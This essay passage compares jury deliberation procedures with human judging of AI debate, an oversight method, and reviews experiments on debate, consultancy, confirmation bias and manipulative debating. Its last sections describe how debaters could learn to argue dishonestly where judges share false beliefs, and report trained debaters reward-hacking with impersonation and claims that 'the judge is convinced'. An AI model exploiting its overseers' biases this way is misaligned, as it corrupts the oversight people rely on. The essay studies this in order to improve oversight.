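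Delphi in its basic form also prevents members from sharing reasons and evidence, which is what makes discussion valuable. If eight jurors first vote guilty and four vote not guilty, the four learn that most people who heard the same trial disagree with them, but not why. If one of the four remembers a receipt that gives the defendant an alibi, she can't tell the others about it. In a variant called Estimate-Talk-Estimate, members discuss their reasons between the two anonymous rounds. Hedden says this variant has succeeded in many settings, although it brings back some of the risks of discussion.

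| Procedure | Are the judgements independent of other jurors? | Can a juror tell the others what they missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | No | Yes |
| Secret vote or average, no discussion | Yes | No |
| Delphi | Only in the first round | No |
| Estimate-Talk-Estimate | Only in the first round | Yes |

For juries, Estimate-Talk-Estimate looks the most promising of these. Like the pair of private ballots described earlier, it would be a much smaller change than silence. This is a guess from research on other tasks, though. The summary after the first round may also not suit a jury, because it would show a majority how close it was to winning unless the organiser kept the result secret until jurors had gone through the evidence.

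We can't learn from real verdicts which procedure is most accurate. As Elster notes, if we had a reliable way to check whether juries were right, we could use it to decide cases and would not need juries. Experimenters can instead stage a crime, so that they know who did it, and give the same evidence to many mock juries that decide in different ways. They would need to include both strong and close cases, because the research on bias suggests that the most accurate procedure may differ between the two.

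### The value of giving reasons

Accuracy may not be all we want from a jury. Broncano-Berrocal and Carter argue that whether a group should deliberate or vote depends on what it is trying to achieve. If its members want to understand the matter, they should deliberate, because they won't get any explanations from a vote. Broncano-Berrocal and Carter think voting is better if the priority is to avoid epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by not taking them seriously as sources of knowledge.

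Understanding matters for verdicts too. Six jurors might vote to convict because they believe the eyewitness, though they think the fingerprints are worthless, while the other six trust the fingerprints but think the eyewitness is lying. A secret ballot would produce a unanimous conviction, although half the jury rejects each piece of evidence. Discussing the case would reveal this. The jurors might still convict, but they would have to ask whether the case was as strong as a unanimous vote would suggest.

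Deliberation can unjustly give some jurors more influence than others, whereas in a secret ballot everyone's vote counts equally. Hedden cites evidence that men speak more than women on juries and that jurors of higher social status speak more than others. Juries that elect their own foreman disproportionately choose men, people of higher social class and whoever is sitting at the end of the table.

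But silence also prevents people who are often ignored from telling the others what they know. In a 2006 study by Sommers, racially diverse mock juries exchanged a wider range of information than all-white ones, partly because white jurors on diverse juries mentioned more facts and made fewer errors. Hedden replies that the study compares deliberating juries only with each other, so it can't show that deliberation beats voting. That is true, but the study does suggest that a silent jury would miss information its members could have shared.

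Another objection is that people may not accept a verdict as legitimate unless the jurors have talked it through. Peter (2016) explains in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* that deliberative democrats consider public deliberation essential to the legitimacy of democratic decisions. The argument applies less well to juries, which deliberate in private and usually don't explain their verdicts. A defendant convicted after two days of discussion knows no more about the jurors' reasons than one convicted by secret ballot. Hedden makes a similar point about public confidence, and notes that some courts already accept non-unanimous verdicts without any obvious loss of trust.

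Still, a defendant could reasonably object to losing his liberty because of a vote by people who never had to defend their opinions. Poama would let each defendant waive deliberation and have the jurors vote separately, because he thinks courts should not impose a procedure of uncertain reliability on the person with the most to lose.

This respects the defendant's interests, but it wouldn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. Guilty and innocent defendants alike would choose whichever procedure they thought was more likely to acquit them. If courts also adopted Hedden's preference for acquitting whenever too few jurors vote to convict, a defendant with a close case would have reason to choose the silent vote, because three jurors with doubts out of twelve would be enough to acquit him and nobody could try to change their minds.

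## What does this imply for human judges of debates between AI systems?

AI debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a person, the debate judge, decides which is right. Researchers hope it will let people supervise systems that know more than they do, much as jurors decide medical negligence cases without being doctors. Debate judges usually weigh the arguments alone, as jurors would if they voted without talking to each other.

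### How an AI debate works

A debate starts with a question and two opposing answers, one right and one wrong. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The right answer was that the United States banned these flights, which held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic flight was not viable.

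The researchers assign each answer to a debater. Both debaters are often copies of the same AI model. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can reply to the other. In this debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The debate judge reads the transcript, picks an answer and says how confident she is. In some versions she can also question the debaters.

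Carro and colleagues did not let their judges look anything up. A judge could check whether a debater contradicted itself, whether it answered the other side's points, and whether its conclusion followed from its claims, but a judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check that it flew. In some other experiments, the debaters can cite verified quotations from a source text, but the judge still can't tell what they have left out.

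The method relies on the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. A debater that denies supersonic airliners existed has to explain away every fact about Concorde, while its opponent needs to find only one claim that the judge will recognise as false. If true answers usually win, developers can also use the verdicts to train AI systems, by rewarding a debater each time it wins. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

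### Early experiments and the usual comparison

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) says they intended it for problems where people find it hard to judge the quality of an AI system's solution. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that they left the question "will humans understand the debates" to experiments.

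Carro and colleagues summarise the early results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped both human and AI judges in this situation. Results are mixed when debaters and judges have the same information. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone.

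These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. Researchers normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate. In Michael and colleagues' study, many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

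This makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. A judge who believes everything such a consultant says will be right only 50% of the time, because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In everyday use, an AI system gives the answer it rates as best. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always accepts it will be too. Researchers call this version open consultancy. For similar reasons, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an experiment with AI judges, uses a consultant that does not have to defend false answers.

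### When judges know that the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people under open consultancy. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions. They gave an initial answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This was in effect a one-round debate without rebuttals.

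Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants did much worse when the model was wrong. It was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 in total, and participants answered 72 of these correctly (38%). The overall figure implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. The 38% overstates how often they caught a mistake, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a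 model that deceives people competently or is consistently mistaken.

Reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it covers the errors that oversight is supposed to catch. People who had read both arguments were also less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave its answer rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the others.

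The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, a more capable model, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Ten other people, who searched the web with no AI assistance, also scored 73%.

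After searching, participants were more confident in the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This was true even of a group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that a few of the model's claims are true may become too sure of its conclusion. This resembles the predecisional distortion found in mock jurors.

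Another possible explanation is that the model, which learned from a lot of online text, gets questions wrong when the most accessible sources are misleading. An unbiased person who searched the web would then be misled too. To rule this out, the researchers would need to randomly assign some people to search without seeing the model's answer. The ten people who worked without AI searched this way, but they were not part of the randomised experiment.

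Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if their conversation went beyond one exchange. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted what the model told them on the rest.

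A person who defers to a model only when she doesn't know the answer can be more accurate than either would be alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose she knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which makes her right 40% of the time. The model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she defers to it whenever she doesn't know, she will be right 68% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). She will lose this advantage once the model knows everything that she does. The reanalysis is only suggestive, though, because people probably talk to a model for longer about harder questions.

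### Judges with different beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, were more optimistic. They surveyed 650 people about their beliefs on COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block viruses less effectively than surgical masks. They gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, using scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

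The table below shows how often judges in each group were right.

| Judges' beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All judges | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. These are percentage-point gaps in accuracy between debate and consultancy after the sessions, not the gains from debate itself, which were about seven points in both groups. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptical judges it was small enough to be due to chance.

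The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so a judge's general view of COVID-19 was a poor guide to whether she would be right about a specific claim. Her initial answer on that claim is more like a juror's premature opinion, and these answers were easy to change. When the consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, she changed her mind 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. So the main problem with consultancy was that judges gave up correct opinions too readily. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

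Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. We would expect this if low-confidence answers are mostly leanings while some high-confidence answers are commitments.

### Why the two studies differ in outlook

The results conflict less than the conclusions because the studies compare people's judgements with different things. Rahman and colleagues found that debate is better than listening to a consultant that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues found that people could not do better than a model that is right 75% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, but the comparison with a randomly assigned consultant can't show whether they would have done better by accepting GPT-4o's own answers.

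Recchia and colleagues also never tested a full debate. Their first study allowed no rebuttals between the two arguments, and participants in the second saw only one side, so the results don't show that debate fails. They do suggest that people tend to follow a system they believe is usually right, even when it is wrong. In both papers, seeing arguments for both answers helped people who would otherwise have heard only from a system that was wrong.

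Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Neither of the two 2026 experiments described next is such a test, because Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant its answers and Liu and colleagues did not test consultancy.

### Human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first said which of two general statements was true, for instance whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two specific answers, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers wrote each false answer to fit the false general statement, so people who believed that statement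 usually chose the wrong answer at first.

Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% among 92 judges, while consultancy left it almost unchanged among 80 (51% before and 49% after). The difference between the final figures could easily be due to chance, but debate seems to have changed judges' minds more selectively. After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched. Yet judges' confidence rose by 16 points out of 100 after consultancy, compared with 10 after debate.

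Debate only partly overcame false beliefs. Judges who held the false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge written debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers made one side argue in a manipulative style. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the culprit.

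It is hard to know how large this effect would be in other debates. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so they may have selected unusually effective ones. They also told the models to argue this way and did not test whether a model would learn to do so in training.

Only 88 participants correctly identified which side had used manipulative arguments, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so some participants may have accused a side of manipulation because they had already rejected it.

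### What carries over from juries

A debate judge who works alone can't be swayed by another judge's early verdict statement, the first few votes or a majority, so the most relevant jury research is on individual leanings. If she favours one answer after the opening arguments, she may underrate the opposing reply, as mock jurors underrate evidence against their side. This is an inference from juries, because none of these experiments asked judges which way they were leaning between debaters' turns.

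Premature opinions may have a smaller effect in a debate than in a trial. A plaintiff's witnesses can testify for days before the defence calls anyone, while an AI debater usually replies within a few hundred words. The debate judge therefore has less time to become attached to one side's account before she hears the other, and she can reread both sides before she decides. However, courts question potential jurors and exclude some whose opinions would stop them from judging the case fairly. An organisation that uses debate judges would need to screen them in a similar way for each topic, and it may not know which beliefs matter.

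The group effects would return if a panel of judges talked to each other. Carro and colleagues tested this with 127 people, who read a debate, answered privately, talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes, and answered privately again. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

These groups differed from juries in two important ways. Their members had all just read the same short debate, so each probably remembered little that the others had missed, and they did not have to agree. Carro and colleagues tested a consensus requirement only on AI judges. It reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% in panels of three copies of the same model. People might respond differently, but this result is a reason to test a unanimity rule before using one for human panels.

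### Choices in designing a debate

When copies of one model argue both sides, organisers could hide which answer the model prefers, though judges may still guess. None of these experiments randomly varied whether judges knew the preferred answer, so the case for hiding it is indirect. Recchia and colleagues' participants followed the model too often when it was wrong, and mock jurors who had seen negative publicity about a defendant interpreted the testimony as more incriminating.

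If the model is right 75% of the time, hiding its answer may well leave a judge less accurate than if she had copied it. But a judge who always copies the model will never catch its mistakes, so the useful measure is how often a judge is right when the model is wrong.

Another option is to tell judges what to look for before the debate starts. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments before they decide, but did not test this. In their study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. That may only mean that the physical evidence was clearer in some stories. The argument for giving the criteria at the start comes from research on pre-instruction, and from the two Arizona juries that seemed to make up their minds before learning that drivers could share the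 blame. A judge who knows in advance that unanswered objections should count against a debater can watch for them during the debate.

Some evidence suggests that debate judges favour the first speaker, but it is hard to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the two stories in which the true side went first may simply have been easier.

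Carro and colleagues tried to avoid order effects by having both debaters write each round at the same time, and by making a second version of each debate with the arguments in the opposite order. These are sensible precautions even if the first speaker has no advantage. If the first speaker does have one, swapping the order will stop it from consistently helping the same side, but won't make any individual judge more accurate. Organisers could also show the two versions to different judges and look more closely at any debate on which the judges disagree.

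If judges are going to discuss a debate, organisers can record their private judgements first. The evidence that this helps comes from other kinds of groups, which were more accurate when members first answered independently. Carro and colleagues recorded private judgements in every group, so we can't tell from their study whether doing so improved the discussion. Their sequence was close to the Estimate-Talk-Estimate method suggested for juries, and the discussion did not improve accuracy. Recording the first answers was still useful, because comparing them with the later answers showed that the groups had become more confident but no more accurate.

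Organisers can also combine judges' votes without any discussion. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. Giving more weight to more confident judges' votes raised this to 65%. Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of any method for panels, 19 points over how the same groups would have voted before the debate.

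Most of that increase came from reading the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, so voting seems to have added roughly the four points that Condorcet's theorem predicts. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time.

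### Training against a judge

The comparison with juries fails when developers use debate to train a system, because a trial settles one dispute, while a system in training may take part in many thousands of debates. Each verdict makes the system more likely to repeat whatever won, so a bias that would change the verdict in an occasional trial can affect everything the system learns.

Suppose debate judges are right 58% of the time. If their mistakes are random, true answers will win more often than false ones, so a system that chooses which answer to defend will earn more reward by choosing the true one. But the judges could also average 58% by being right 76% of the time on half the topics and 40% on the other half, where they share a false belief. On that second half, the false answer will win 60% of the time. A system that can tell the two halves apart will earn the most reward by arguing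 honestly on the first and dishonestly on the second. With more verdicts from these judges, it would only learn this strategy more reliably.

In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who held the false general belief were right 44% of the time after a debate, so training AI systems on their verdicts alone would have rewarded false answers more often than true ones. A consistent bias can therefore be worse for training than a larger number of random errors.

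Trial lawyers also learn what persuades juries, and some hire consultants. But a lawyer sees relatively few verdicts in a career and faces different jurors each time, so she has far less chance to discover a weakness that most jurors share.

Experiments with AI judges show that AI debaters can learn to exploit such weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a debater trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that "The judge is convinced". Debate offered some protection. When the researchers weakened the judge but let the first debater rebut its opponent, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge without a rebuttal. The judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training. People may have different weaknesses from AI judges, so we can't infer from these results how quickly a system would learn to exploit a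 human judge.

Debate judging also has an advantage over jury trials, because developers can show the same debate to many judges and include questions with known answers. They can then look for topics on which judges keep making the same mistake, and avoid training on verdicts about those topics. This reveals biases only on questions that someone can already answer, but developers most need debate for questions whose answers nobody can check.
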